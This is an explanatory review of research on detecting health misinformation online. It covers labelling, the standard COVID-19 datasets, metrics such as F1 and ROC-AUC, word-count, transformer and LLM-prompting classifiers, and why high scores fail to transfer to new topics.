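# Detecting AI-generated and human-written health misinformation online from content, spread and source

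## What counts as health misinformation, and how does a detector learn to recognise it?

Health misinformation is a health claim that is false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is narrower and covers only false information spread to deceive. Both circulate on news sites, blogs, forums and social networks in far greater volume than professional fact-checkers can investigate. To help with this, computer scientists have since the 2010s been developing detectors, which are programs that score how likely a post, an article or a single claim is to be misinformation.

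Much of the evidence on detecting false health claims comes from English text about COVID-19. *Automatic detection of health misinformation* (Schlicht, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 papers selected from a search of the computer-science literature in April 2022. Of these, 58% dealt with pandemics, about two thirds dealt with social media, and 72% used only English text.

### Why health is a hard case

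For practical reasons, researchers mostly leave intention out of the definition. *CoAID* (Cui and Lee, 2020) treats misinformation and disinformation as one category because a program has virtually no way to tell what an author intended. A parent who shares a false fever remedy in good faith may post the same words as the company that invented it to sell pills.

The phrase "at the time" matters more in medicine than it might elsewhere. Schlicht and colleagues point out that whether a claim is true can change as scientists accept new evidence. Early in the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not state clearly whether masks worked against COVID-19, because the science was unsettled. *Combating Health Misinformation in Social Media* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how misinformation campaigns later used that hesitation to present masks as a political tool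 for controlling people. A detector trained on one month's verdicts will keep applying them until somebody retrains it, even if the evidence has changed.

Some misleading claims are partly true. Dai, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer*, note that small changes can make accurate information misleading, such as presenting an association as a cause or confusing relative and absolute risk. If a pill lowers the risk of a disease from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, saying it "halves your risk" is correct but misleads most readers. Other claims are true only for some patients. Dai and colleagues note that as of 2019 US regulators had approved only one kind of stem-cell therapy, for disorders of blood production. The claim "Stem cells can treat your disease" may therefore be true for a patient with such a disorder but unproven for nearly everyone else.

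Fact-checkers' ratings reflect how hard it is to decide what counts as health misinformation. In *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset*, Srba, Pecher and colleagues (2022) gathered about 3,500 medical claims from seven fact-checking sites and converted the ratings to one scale. They counted 983 false claims, 259 true ones and 199 in between. More than half of the claims had no verdict, mostly because one site waits until enough experts have answered. Most detectors nevertheless sort everything into two classes.

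Chen and colleagues also see an advantage in health, because tested medical science can settle most disputes, which is seldom possible in politics. That seems right for claims about drinking bleach, but such evidence helps much less with a disease that is only three months old.

### One post, three signals

Suppose a man who sells herbs writes a short article headlined "Thistle-root tea dissolves tumours in 30 days". The example is invented, but it resembles real health misinformation. Dai and colleagues cite a claim, which drew around a million engagements on Facebook, that ginger kills cancer 10,000 times more effectively than chemotherapy.

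While the article is still a draft, the only signal is the content signal, which is the evidence in the words and sometimes the images. Examples are a promise of miraculously fast results, the absence of any named study, and a photograph of a smiling patient. This signal is already complete, so resharing the article adds nothing to it. If the herb seller shortens the article to a one-line post, the detector has less evidence to use.

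Next he publishes the item. Papanikou, Papadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Health Misinformation in Social Networks*, distinguish the author, who creates an item, from the publisher, who first posts it on the platform. Here the same man is both. The detector can now use a source signal, which consists of his website's reputation, the age of his account and what else he has posted. If he registered the site and the account that morning, this signal contains almost no information.

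The propagation signal is the last to become available. It consists of who shared or replied to an item, in what order and how fast, and it grows with the cascade, the tree formed by a post and all the reshares that descend from it. No cascade exists when an item is first posted, and many items never develop a large one. *ReCOVery* (Zhou and Ferrara, 2020) traced 2,029 news articles about the coronavirus on Twitter and found that 282 were never shared and over 80% had fewer than 100 tweets.

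Replies are also part of this signal, though a weak part for health claims. Many sceptical comments can be a useful warning about a political claim, but few lay readers can judge a claim about tumours. Cui and Lee looked at the comments under a World Health Organization tweet that said there was no evidence that saline nose rinses prevent COVID-19. Most of the comments were unrelated or useless, and some contained misinformation.

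### From labelled examples to a score

Nearly every health misinformation detector is built with supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples already labelled with the right answer. The examples in a 2021 competition called Constraint are typical. *Constraint 2021* (2021), a paper by one of the competing teams, illustrates the task with two posts. The one labelled fake reads "If you take Crocin thrice a day you are safe" (Crocin is a brand of paracetamol), and the one labelled real says that masks can protect against the virus.

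The program first turns each post into numbers. Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting an Infodemic*, who built the Constraint data, used a scheme called tf-idf: each word gets a number that rises with its frequency in the post and falls with the number of posts that contain it. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

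z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights and the constant b. The program scores the labelled posts, compares the scores with the labels, adjusts b and the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. If "Crocin" appears mostly in fake posts, its weight rises. A transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and today's language models, replaces the word counts with a representation of each word in its context, but it still learns by scoring labelled posts and correcting its errors in the same way.

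To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the detector flags a post. The detector also has to be tested on posts that played no part in training. Patwa and colleagues divided their 10,700 posts into 6,420 for training, 2,140 for validation (comparing methods and settings) and 2,140 for the final test. Their best classifier scored 93.5% on the validation posts and 93.3% on the test posts. The similar scores suggest that the validation result was not just luck, but they are little evidence of how well the classifier would handle next year's rumours, since both sets came from the same collection of posts.

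### What the scores measure

Take an invented test of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are false, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of false items that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73 and drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. F1 for the true claims, calculated the same way, is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, here 0.85.

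Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 94% in this example. A program that flagged nothing would still reach 90%.

The remaining measure, ROC-AUC, does not depend on a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold helps a detector catch more false claims but also makes it flag more true ones. A ROC curve plots recall against the share of true claims wrongly flagged (here 40 of 900, or 4.4%) at every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Neither axis of the curve depends on how common misinformation is, whereas precision falls as misinformation gets rarer.

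Papers differ in which of these figures they report, and the choice can change how good a detector appears. In the first tests on CoAID in 2020, Cui and Lee had 135 false articles and 1,568 true ones, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 92% of the time. One of their standard methods, a random forest, had a precision of 0.61, which looks respectable, but a recall of only 0.06. With a quarter of the articles held back for testing, it found about two of roughly 34 false articles. The best detector that Zhou and Ferrara tried on their news articles had an F1 of 0.83 for reliable articles and 0.67 for unreliable ones, and only the second score measures how well it catches misinformation. The 93.3% that Patwa and colleagues reported is an average across classes, weighted by class size.

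Developers also choose a detector's threshold. Srba and colleagues built a program that looks for known claims inside articles, and set its threshold to give a recall of around 0.4, which meant it missed more than half of the claims that were there. At that setting, 91% of its matches were correct.

### Where the labels come from

All of these measures compare the detector's output with the labels, so they can be no more reliable than the labels. Dataset builders get the labels in three ways.

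One way to label training examples is to borrow a fact-checker's verdict. The verdict rests on an investigation with published reasons, but it applies to a claim, and the detector usually reads whole articles or posts. Someone therefore has to check how each article treats the claim. Srba and colleagues had 28 annotators read articles next to fact-checked claims and decide whether the claim was present and which side the article took. Two annotators had to agree before a label counted. Of the 309 pairs with a label for the article's position, the article supported the claim in 203, contradicted it in 86 and was neutral in 20. Giving every article the verdict of the claim it mentioned would have labelled more than a quarter of them backwards.

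Sun, He and colleagues (2023) took a similar risk with tweets in *Med-MMHL*. They searched Twitter for each news article's title and gave every tweet they found the article's label. A tweet that quoted a false headline to mock it was therefore labelled false.

Another way is to have people judge each item directly. The most careful health example comes from HealthNewsReview.org, which assessed American health journalism from 2005 to 2018. At least two reviewers with years of experience in health marked each item on ten criteria, including whether it quantified benefits and harms, discussed costs and used independent sources. Dai and colleagues turned these reviews into the FakeHealth dataset by labelling as "fake" every item rated below 3 out of 5. A story can be accurate in every sentence and still fail on cost, harms and sourcing, so the label measures poor reporting rather than proven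 falsehood. *ANTi-Vax* (2022), by Hayawi and colleagues, uses a simpler scheme that labels each tweet about COVID-19 vaccines as misinformation or not.

The easiest way to label articles is to rate the publisher and apply that rating to everything it publishes. Zhou and Ferrara used two rating services, NewsGuard, which scores news sites from 0 to 100, and Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades their factual accuracy. They counted a site as reliable only if it scored above 90 and had a high factual grade, and as unreliable only if it scored below 30 and had a low grade. Sixty sites met these criteria, which gave them labels for 2,029 articles. Reliable sites sometimes publish false articles and unreliable sites sometimes publish true ones, so Srba and colleagues would use such labels only as weak evidence.

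Many datasets take their false items from fact-checks and their true items from trusted publishers, because fact-checkers rarely check true statements. Cui and Lee counted articles from nine outlets as true without a verdict on each one. One of the nine was WebMD, whose stories averaged 2.82 in the HealthNewsReview.org ratings, just below the threshold under which Dai and colleagues call a story fake. In the Constraint data, the real posts are tweets from 14 official and media accounts and average 32 words, compared with 22 for the fake posts. A detector trained on this data could use length as a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

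Labellers cannot settle some claims from the text alone. Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, had eight experts examine 1,230 claims from 29 datasets on health and other subjects. All eight concluded that at least half of the claims were impossible to judge without further evidence.

### The standard datasets

The same few collections recur throughout the research.

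| Dataset | Material and period | Size | Basis of the "false" label | Basis of the "true" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeHealth, Dai and colleagues | News stories and press releases on treatments and tests, Dec 2009–2018 | 763 false, 1,533 true | Expert rating below 3 of 5 | Expert rating of 3 or more |
| CoAID, Cui and Lee | COVID-19 articles and short claims, Dec 2019–Sept 2020 | 232 false, 4,019 true; 296,000 tweets and replies | Mostly fact-checkers' verdicts | Mostly publication by a trusted outlet |
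| ReCOVery, Zhou and Ferrara | COVID-19 news, Jan–May 2020 | 665 unreliable, 1,364 reliable; 140,820 tweets | Low publisher rating | High publisher rating |
| Constraint, Patwa and colleagues | COVID-19 posts, 2020 | 5,100 false, 5,600 true | Fact-checkers' verdicts | Tweets from 14 official and media accounts |
| *ANTi-Vax* | Tweets on COVID-19 vaccines, Dec 2020–July 2021 | 5,751 false, 9,322 other | Label on each tweet | Label on each tweet |
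| Monant, Srba and colleagues | Health articles and blogs, 1998–Feb 2022 | 317,000 articles, 3,500 claims; 573 hand-labelled pairs, 51,000 automatic ones | Verdict on the claim plus the article's position | The same |
| Med-MMHL, Sun and colleagues | Articles, claims and tweets on 15 diseases, 2017–May 2023 | Articles: 2,564 false, 3,455 true; claims: 3,567 and 2,283; tweets: 6,927 and 7,738 | Fact-checkers' verdicts; ChatGPT alterations | Medical websites; fact-checkers' corrections |

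COVID-19_FNIR, another pandemic collection, follows the Constraint recipe, with false items from fact-checks and true ones from news publishers' verified Twitter accounts.

Descriptions of these datasets in later papers need checking against the originals. *From Generation to Detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReCOVery contains 118,339 reliable and 28,274 unreliable articles. Those figures match the sums of four overlapping rows in the original statistics (articles, articles with images, articles that people shared, and tweets). The paper also gives January 2021 as the end of the ANTi-Vax collection, while *Aspect-based classification of vaccine misinformation*, which reuses the data, gives 21 July.

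A more serious problem is that the data are disappearing. Twitter's terms let researchers publish only tweet IDs, so anyone who wanted the text had to request it from the platform, and got it only if the tweet still existed. In 2023 Twitter, now X, restricted access to the interface used for these requests. Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to combine four older health datasets, left out all the tweets. News articles disappear too, because sites take down outdated or misleading pages, on their own initiative or after complaints. By mid-2020, Zhou and Ferrara had noticed that some articles from earlier that year were already gone, along with several notorious false-news sites.

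The pages and tweets that disappear from a dataset are unlikely to be a random sample. Misleading pages are more likely to be removed than a hospital's advice on hand-washing, so an old dataset probably loses its false examples faster than its true ones. Two teams that downloaded the same dataset in different years may have trained their detectors on different material. Research on propagation suffers most, because it uses the tweets themselves as evidence.

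### Who wrote it is a separate question

Language models such as ChatGPT have added the question of authorship, meaning whether a person, a machine or both wrote a text, to the question of veracity. Authorship is independent of veracity, so human-written and machine-written texts can each be true or false, though not every dataset includes all four combinations. The numbers below are the article counts for each combination in Med-MMHL's main detection task.

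| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | A hospital's page on flu symptoms (3,455) | The thistle-root article (469) |
| **Machine-written** | A chatbot's correct summary of vaccine advice (0) | A true article with some sentences reversed by ChatGPT (2,095) |

The zero comes from the way Sun and colleagues made their machine-written articles. They had ChatGPT take true articles, replace between 10% and 50% of the sentences with ones expressing the opposite opinion, and then refine the language of the whole article. They didn't have it refine any true articles without falsifying them, so every article in ChatGPT's style in this dataset is false. A detector can therefore score well by recognising that style, but it would then flag an accurate patient leaflet that a doctor had tidied up with ChatGPT.

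Zhang and colleagues built a dataset of reliable and unreliable articles written by language models. They had GPT-4o summarise 5,776 human-written articles, then gave the summaries to five other models, which wrote 28,880 new articles. Each new article keeps the reliability label of its original. If a model leaves out the false claim from an unreliable article, the new article is sound but still labelled unreliable.

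## How do classifiers recognise false health claims from wording, and how accurate are they?

Detectors that use only the text of a post have reached F1 scores of 85% to 99% on Constraint, the collection of COVID-19 posts from 2020. The methods range from counting words to prompting a large language model, and the more complex ones mostly score higher. None of the methods described here looks up medical evidence. Most learn which wording is more common in posts labelled false, and how much this helps them recognise false claims depends on where the dataset's builders found their true and false posts.

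### Counting words

A word's TF-IDF value is its term frequency (TF) multiplied by its inverse document frequency (IDF). Khemani, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting health misinformation*, write them as follows:

TF = times the word appears in the post / number of words in the post

IDF = log(number of posts in the collection / number of posts containing the word)

In an invented collection of 1,000 posts, post A is "Garlic tea cures flu. Garlic works." Post B is "No study shows garlic cures flu." Ten of the 1,000 posts contain the word "garlic", so its IDF is log(1,000/10), or 4.61 with natural logarithms. "Garlic" makes up two of the six words in post A, so its TF-IDF value there is 2/6 × 4.61, or 1.54.

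| Word | Posts containing it | IDF | Value in post A | Value in post B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| garlic | 10 | 4.61 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| tea | 20 | 3.91 | 0.65 | 0 |
| cures | 50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| study | 50 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| shows | 50 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| flu | 100 | 2.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| works | 100 | 2.30 | 0.38 | 0 |
| no | 200 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.27 |

The word "no" makes post B contradict post A, but TF-IDF gives it a low value because it is common. Many programs delete it before counting. Patwa and colleagues, for example, removed common "stop words", and standard lists of stop words include "no" and "not". TF-IDF also ignores word order, so it gives identical numbers to "Masks stop the virus, not oxygen" and "Masks stop oxygen, not the virus".

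The values then go into a classifier. A linear support vector machine (SVM) adds up weighted values much as logistic regression does, but it is trained to find the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. On the Constraint test posts, the SVM had an F1 of 93.3%, compared with 92.0% for logistic regression, 87.0% for gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees) and 85.4% for a single decision tree.

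The dataset's vocabulary helps explain why such a crude method does so well. The ten most frequent words in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "number", "total", "reported" and "confirmed", while the fake posts' top ten include "trump", "says", "video" and "vaccine". Many of the real posts are official bulletins with daily counts, so a classifier can get most of the way to 93% by telling bulletins from everything else.

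Khemani and colleagues tried several methods on 15,635 tweets about COVID-19 and other health topics. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was right 86% of the time. A graph neural network was right 93.9% of the time with TF-IDF values, but only 85% with BERT's representations. The graph linked related texts and had no information about who shared them. Khemani and colleagues describe the tweets as newly collected, but at least three of the paper's printed examples are also in Constraint, so this is not an independent confirmation.

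Word counts are better suited to identifying what a story covers. Liu, Alsghaier and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Interpretation of a Criteria-Driven System*, used TF-IDF, a weighted word count, to predict how expert reviewers at HealthNewsReview.org had rated health stories on three of their criteria. The ROC-AUC was 0.88 for whether a story discussed costs, 0.76 for harms and 0.73 for conflicts of interest. Costs are probably the easiest to detect because stories about them use a small, predictable vocabulary. A story that discusses a drug's price and side effects can still be wrong about whether the drug works.

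### Features chosen by hand

Researchers can also decide in advance which properties of a text might matter and write a formula for each. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation*, use 27 such features. One is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

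Here are four of their features for two more invented posts, "Thistle tea cures cancer! Order now!" and "Randomised trials have not demonstrated any benefit."

| Feature | Thistle post | Trials post |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 3.3 | 14.1 |
| Exclamation marks per word | 0.33 | 0 |
| Urgency words ("now", "urgent", "act", "immediately") per word | 0.17 | 0 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 1 | 1 |

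The first three features separate the posts clearly. The last is meant to measure vocabulary variety, but it is useless here because hardly any word repeats in a text this short. Other features in the set count certainty words such as "definitely", words in capitals, instructions such as "share this", and signs of sourcing such as "according to" or a link. Counts of medical terms, or of commercial terms such as "order" and "discount", work the same way.

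Emotion is harder to measure. Sikosana and colleagues use VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a text is from a word list. They warn that it cannot distinguish authors who endorse a quoted claim from those who reject it, and that sarcasm and negation can distort its scores. A post that quotes a frightening vaccine rumour to correct it may get much the same score as the post that started the rumour.

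The most useful features depend on the kind of text. In research surveyed by Papanikou and colleagues, style and medical vocabulary are useful for formal medical writing, and emotional language is useful for posts that draw many reactions. For informal posts, data on how they spread and on user profiles can add useful evidence.

Hand-made features let a moderator see why a post got its score. They are also easy to manipulate, since the tea seller can delete his exclamation marks and add "according to a study" in a few seconds. They bring a modest gain on Constraint. Sikosana and colleagues cite an SVM that combined short word sequences with readability and punctuation features and reached an F1 of 95.2%, about two points above the SVM with TF-IDF alone.

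### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer such as BERT first learns to predict hidden words in a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then add a small classification layer and fine-tune the whole network on labelled posts. Because the network uses each word's context, the two sentences about masks and oxygen no longer produce identical numbers.

*g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020), by the team that won the Constraint competition, gives the clearest comparison of methods. It reports F1 for the fake class on the same 2,140 validation posts. An SVM with simple word counts scored 88.4%, BERT 96.8%, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training recipe, 97.6%. CT-BERT scored highest, at 98.4%. It is BERT with extra pre-training on tweets about COVID-19 from January to April 2020, so its training data already included the pandemic's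 slang, hashtags and names.

Other models get their extra pre-training from medical text, such as the biomedical papers used for BioBERT. This should help more with a long article about a drug than with a tweet, since tweets rarely use the language of journal abstracts. The review *Disinformation detection in the medical domain* (Mammadaliyev and Shahbazov, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of COVID-19 tweets in which domain-adapted models again did particularly well, though the analysis also warned of overfitting.

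For the final test, Glazkova and colleagues trained three copies of CT-BERT and took a majority vote of their predictions. This gave an F1 of 98.7%, the highest of 166 teams, or roughly 28 errors in 2,140 posts. The SVM of Patwa and colleagues made about 143 errors.

Gautam, Venktesh and Masud (2021), in *Fake News Detection System using XLNet model with Topic Distributions*, combined XLNet, a transformer, with topic distributions from LDA, a statistical method that treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. Their system had an F1 of 96.7%, two points behind the winner, although Sikosana and colleagues describe it as the top model in the competition. Gundapu and Mamidi (2021), in *Transformer based Automatic COVID-19 Fake News Detection System*, combined three transformers and came fifth with 98.6%.

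| Method on Constraint | Source | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| TF-IDF and SVM | Patwa and colleagues, 2020 | 93.3% |
| XLNet with topics | Gautam and colleagues, 2021 | 96.7% |
| Small transformer with 27 hand-made features | Sikosana and colleagues, 2026 | 97.7% (own split of the data) |
| BERT, ALBERT and XLNet together | Gundapu and Mamidi, 2021 | 98.6% |
| Three CT-BERT models | Glazkova and colleagues, 2020 | 98.7% |
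| Several transformers, plus rules for usernames and link domains | Das and colleagues, 2021 | 98.8% |

The system in the last row, from *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Das, Basak and Dutta, 2021), came joint eighth with 98.3%. It overtook the winner after the competition, when the team added rules based on the usernames and web domains in the posts. These are signals about the source, even though they appear in the text. Glazkova and colleagues likewise left in mentions of other accounts, because naming a major news channel such as CNN tended to indicate a real post. Their RoBERTa model lost almost two points when they removed hashtags, links and emoji. A rumour that mentions CNN would presumably also be more likely to be classified as real.

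The winning detector's mistakes also reflect the vocabulary of the data. It often missed false reports about the number of people infected, which read like official bulletins, but was less likely to miss false claims about miracle cures. It also sometimes flagged true posts about vaccines or politics. These errors suggest that it relied on wording and had not learned to judge the claims themselves.

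Researchers still fine-tune these older models. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection* (Pennsylvania State University, 2026) merges the Constraint and COVID-19_FNIR datasets and reports accuracies of 98.5% for BERT, 97.6% for T5 and 94.6% for GPT-2. The team did not test the detectors on live social media. Scores this high on data from 2020 leave little room to show that a new method is better. Accuracy can also fall sharply on other health topics.

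### Combining features with a transformer

The detector that Sikosana and colleagues built in 2026 combines 27 hand-made features with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. DistilBERT turns each post into 768 numbers. Four of the hand-made features cover rhetoric, four cover stance (support, denial, query or comment), and the authors call the other 19 psychological. They chose these 19 using two theories, one about how people respond to persuasion and one about how they form an intention to act. The features are counts and ratios from the text, and the study did not measure any reader's psychology.

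The detector had an almost perfect ROC-AUC of 0.9999 on COVID-19_FNIR, a dataset of about 7,600 posts, and 0.886 on a collection of tweets about mpox (formerly monkeypox). It was then retrained with one group of features missing at a time, a procedure known as ablation. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Version | Constraint | Mpox | COVID-19_FNIR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full detector | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.993 |
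| Without rhetoric features | 0.914 | 0.799 | 0.990 |
| Without stance features | 0.907 | 0.782 | 0.987 |
| Without psychological features | 0.893 | 0.767 | 0.978 |
| Without DistilBERT | 0.834 | 0.720 | 0.903 |

Removing DistilBERT lowers performance more than removing any other component in all three collections. Without it, the 27 hand-made features still reach an F1 of 0.90 on COVID-19_FNIR. These features include no medical facts, so the false and true posts in that collection must differ greatly in style, which is unsurprising because they come from different kinds of source.

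The Constraint column is harder to believe. Without the psychological features, the detector still has DistilBERT and eight other features, yet its F1 is 0.893, lower than the 0.933 that Patwa and colleagues got from TF-IDF and an SVM. Plain BERT reached 0.968 in tests by Glazkova and colleagues. The studies split the data and averaged scores differently, but those differences are hardly enough to explain the gap. The retrained versions may have trained badly, in which case the extra features add less than the table suggests. Sikosana and colleagues used one random seed and one data split, and they list repeated runs and statistical tests as future work.

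They suggest that mpox misinformation is harder to classify because the tweets are short and contain partial truths. They also compare their F1 of 0.81 with 0.91 in an earlier study, but that study's title describes it as sentiment analysis, so the two scores may not be for the same task.

The same paper introduces a "Cognitive Propagation Score", and the name invites a misunderstanding. It contains no propagation signal at all. The formula uses only the text:

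score = 0.2 × grade + 0.4 × adjectives + 0.4 × (sentiment + adjectives + punctuation marks + characters) / 4

The character count is not scaled, so each character adds 0.1 to the score. In the Constraint dataset, the average post has 183 characters, which contribute about 18 points to an average score of 23, so the score mostly measures length. Real posts average 218 characters and fake ones 143, so length alone puts real posts 7.5 points higher on average. The paper presents the score as an aid to ranking posts for review and states that it has not been validated with human judges.

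The detector also has an output that estimates spread. For mpox, this output was trained on actual likes, retweets and replies. Constraint and COVID-19_FNIR have no such data, so there it was trained to match a substitute score that another program calculates from the text. The rank correlation of 0.995 on COVID-19_FNIR therefore shows only that the detector can reproduce a score calculated from text.

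### Prompting a large language model

A large language model can classify posts without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt that defines misinformation, includes the post and asks for a yes or no. This is zero-shot prompting, and few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples. Unlike a classifier trained on word counts, the model can also use medical knowledge from its pre-training. Mammadaliyev and Shahbazov describe a 2023 study in which GPT-4, prompted this way, matched or beat earlier detectors on several general fact-checking benchmarks but did worse on claims that depended on context.

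Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent test on health posts in *Beyond Binary Detection*. They collected 134,213 posts from 24 Reddit communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Misinformation is rare there, and a random sample would have given experts few examples to review, so the researchers first had Qwen, an open-weight model, label every post. It flagged 1,813 as misinformation. They added an equal number of posts that Qwen had not flagged and had GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the combined set. All four models labelled 369 posts as misinformation. The researchers drew 200 posts from these and 200 from the posts that all four labelled as free of misinformation.

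Two experts in cancer care labelled the 400 posts independently, and an experienced oncologist settled their disagreements. To measure agreement the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement on whether a post contained misinformation was high, with a kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The remaining disagreements often concerned people who were asking a question or telling a personal story. For example, one user wondered whether an Epsom salt bath might help an inflamed prostate, and it is hard to say whether that spreads an unproven remedy or just asks about one.

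In the final labelling, the experts judged that 161 posts contained misinformation, 235 did not and 4 were unclear. At least 39 of the 200 posts that all four models had flagged were therefore not labelled as misinformation.

The team then tested 21 language models on 390 of the posts, using another ten as examples in the prompts. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the best weighted F1 at 0.896, but Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 0.893 and GPT-4o, two years older than GPT-5.5, reached 0.891. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini for the full collection because they cost less and missed fewer false posts, each with a recall of 0.98. The published rates imply that GPT-4o found 153 of the 156 misinformation posts and wrongly flagged 40 of the 234 others, a precision of about 0.79.

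These figures probably overstate how well the models perform, because the test posts came from pools on which models already agreed. Borderline posts, which models classified differently, had little chance of being included. Three of the four models that helped select the posts were also among the 21 tested. The labels that posts carried when the team selected them matched the experts' verdicts with a kappa of 0.78, which corresponds to about 89% agreement with 200 posts per label. A model could therefore score around 0.89 just by repeating the earlier models' labels, including their mistakes. This would also explain why two years of progress in language models made so little difference.

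GPT-4o and Gemini agreed much less on the rest of the collection than on the test set, which indicates how much easier the test posts were. In the test set, at least one model flagged 196 posts, and both flagged 189 of those (96%). Among the other 133,813 posts, at least one model flagged 4,883, and both flagged 1,730 of those (35%). Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only those 1,730 posts for further analysis. They make up 1.29% of the 133,813 posts, but the researchers warn that this figure is not an estimate of how common misinformation is in these communities.

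The models' recall on ordinary posts is also unknown. The two models classed 128,930 posts as free of misinformation. If 1% of these did contain it, the models would have missed about 1,290 posts, nearly as many as they both flagged. Measuring recall would require experts to label a large random sample, an expensive step that the team's sampling method avoided.

Pessianzadeh and colleagues also asked the models to describe the misinformation. The best F1 was 0.96 for its topic, 0.67 for the author's stance towards it and 0.40 for how much harm it might do. The experts also often disagreed about harm, with a kappa of 0.30 for the choice between low, moderate and high risk. Their final ratings classed 58% of the misinformation posts in their sample as low risk, while Gemini classed only 30% of the 1,730 posts from the full collection as low risk. The two sets contain different posts, so some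 of the gap may reflect real differences in risk. But a platform could not rely on these ratings to review the most dangerous posts first.

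## Why do high test scores not carry over to new health topics?

A detector that scores 98% on one collection of COVID-19 posts can do worse than guessing on another. The main reason is that the training posts often come from a few sources, and telling those sources apart is easier than telling true claims from false ones. Datasets also differ in what they count as false, and some posts contain too little text for any classifier to judge.

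### Learning the house style

Suppose a team collects 500 false posts from a herb seller's website and 500 true posts from a health agency. Every post from the herb seller ends with "Follow us for more natural cures", a line the agency never uses. Also, 70% of the false posts and 10% of the true ones promise a cure.

A classifier that flags every post promising a cure labels 350 false posts and 450 true ones correctly, or 80% of the 1,000 posts. One that flags every post with the closing line labels all 1,000 correctly, so training puts most of the weight on that line. The table compares the two rules on new posts, assuming that promises of a cure stay as common as before.

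| Test posts | Accuracy, closing line | Accuracy, promise of a cure |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the same two sources | 100% | 80% |
| From other sources, none of which use the line | 50% | 80% |
| From other sources, where only the true posts use the line | 0% | 80% |

Testing on held-back original posts would not expose the problem, because those posts come from the same two sources. Even if the line were deleted, the classifier could rely on the agency's date format or sentence length instead.

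Even an external test can fail to reveal the shortcut if its false and true items come from different kinds of sources, as in the training data. *COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* describes an external test with about 4,000 false items from Poynter, a journalism institute that collects fact-checks, and about 3,000 true ones from six news outlets. A classifier that had only learned to tell fact-checkers' entries from news articles could pass it.

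### Do the COVID-19 scores depend on shortcuts?

The evidence suggests that high scores on at least two of the standard datasets largely reflect word patterns specific to those datasets, which may not hold for new health topics. Thibault and colleagues gave a random forest only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. On CoAID, it predicted the labels so much better than chance that they advise caution when training or testing on that dataset.

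The clearest evidence on Constraint comes from *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021). A RoBERTa detector trained on Constraint got a weighted F1 of 98.1% on Constraint's test posts, but 33.7% on another collection of COVID-19 tweets. In a sample of 200 tweets from that second collection, it caught nearly all of the 28 false ones but also flagged about 80% of the 172 true ones. The detector had probably learned to treat anything that didn't read like an official bulletin as false. Some of the drop may also come from the labels, because annotators for the second collection judged how far a tweet appeared to contain false information.

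Bang and colleagues tried to fix this by discarding most of the training posts. They estimated how much each post helped or harmed the detector on a small labelled sample, which included 60 tweets from the new collection, and kept the best 64 of 6,420. Weighted F1 on Constraint fell to 87.7%. On the new tweets it rose to 54.3%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 80%, so the detector was still not useful there.

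Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, counted false alarms without labelling any comments. Nobody could have posted misinformation about COVID-19 before the disease appeared, so whenever a detector flags an earlier comment, it is wrong. They ran four BERT detectors on a million of these older comments from US news networks' YouTube channels. The detector trained on CoAID had an F1 of 0.91 for false items on CoAID's own test set, but it flagged 62% of the old comments. The other three flagged between 2% and 18%.

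The CoAID detector's F1 of 0.77 for false items on a dataset of COVID-19 rumours is weak evidence that it transferred. Two thirds of the items there are false, so labelling every item false would have given an F1 of 0.80.

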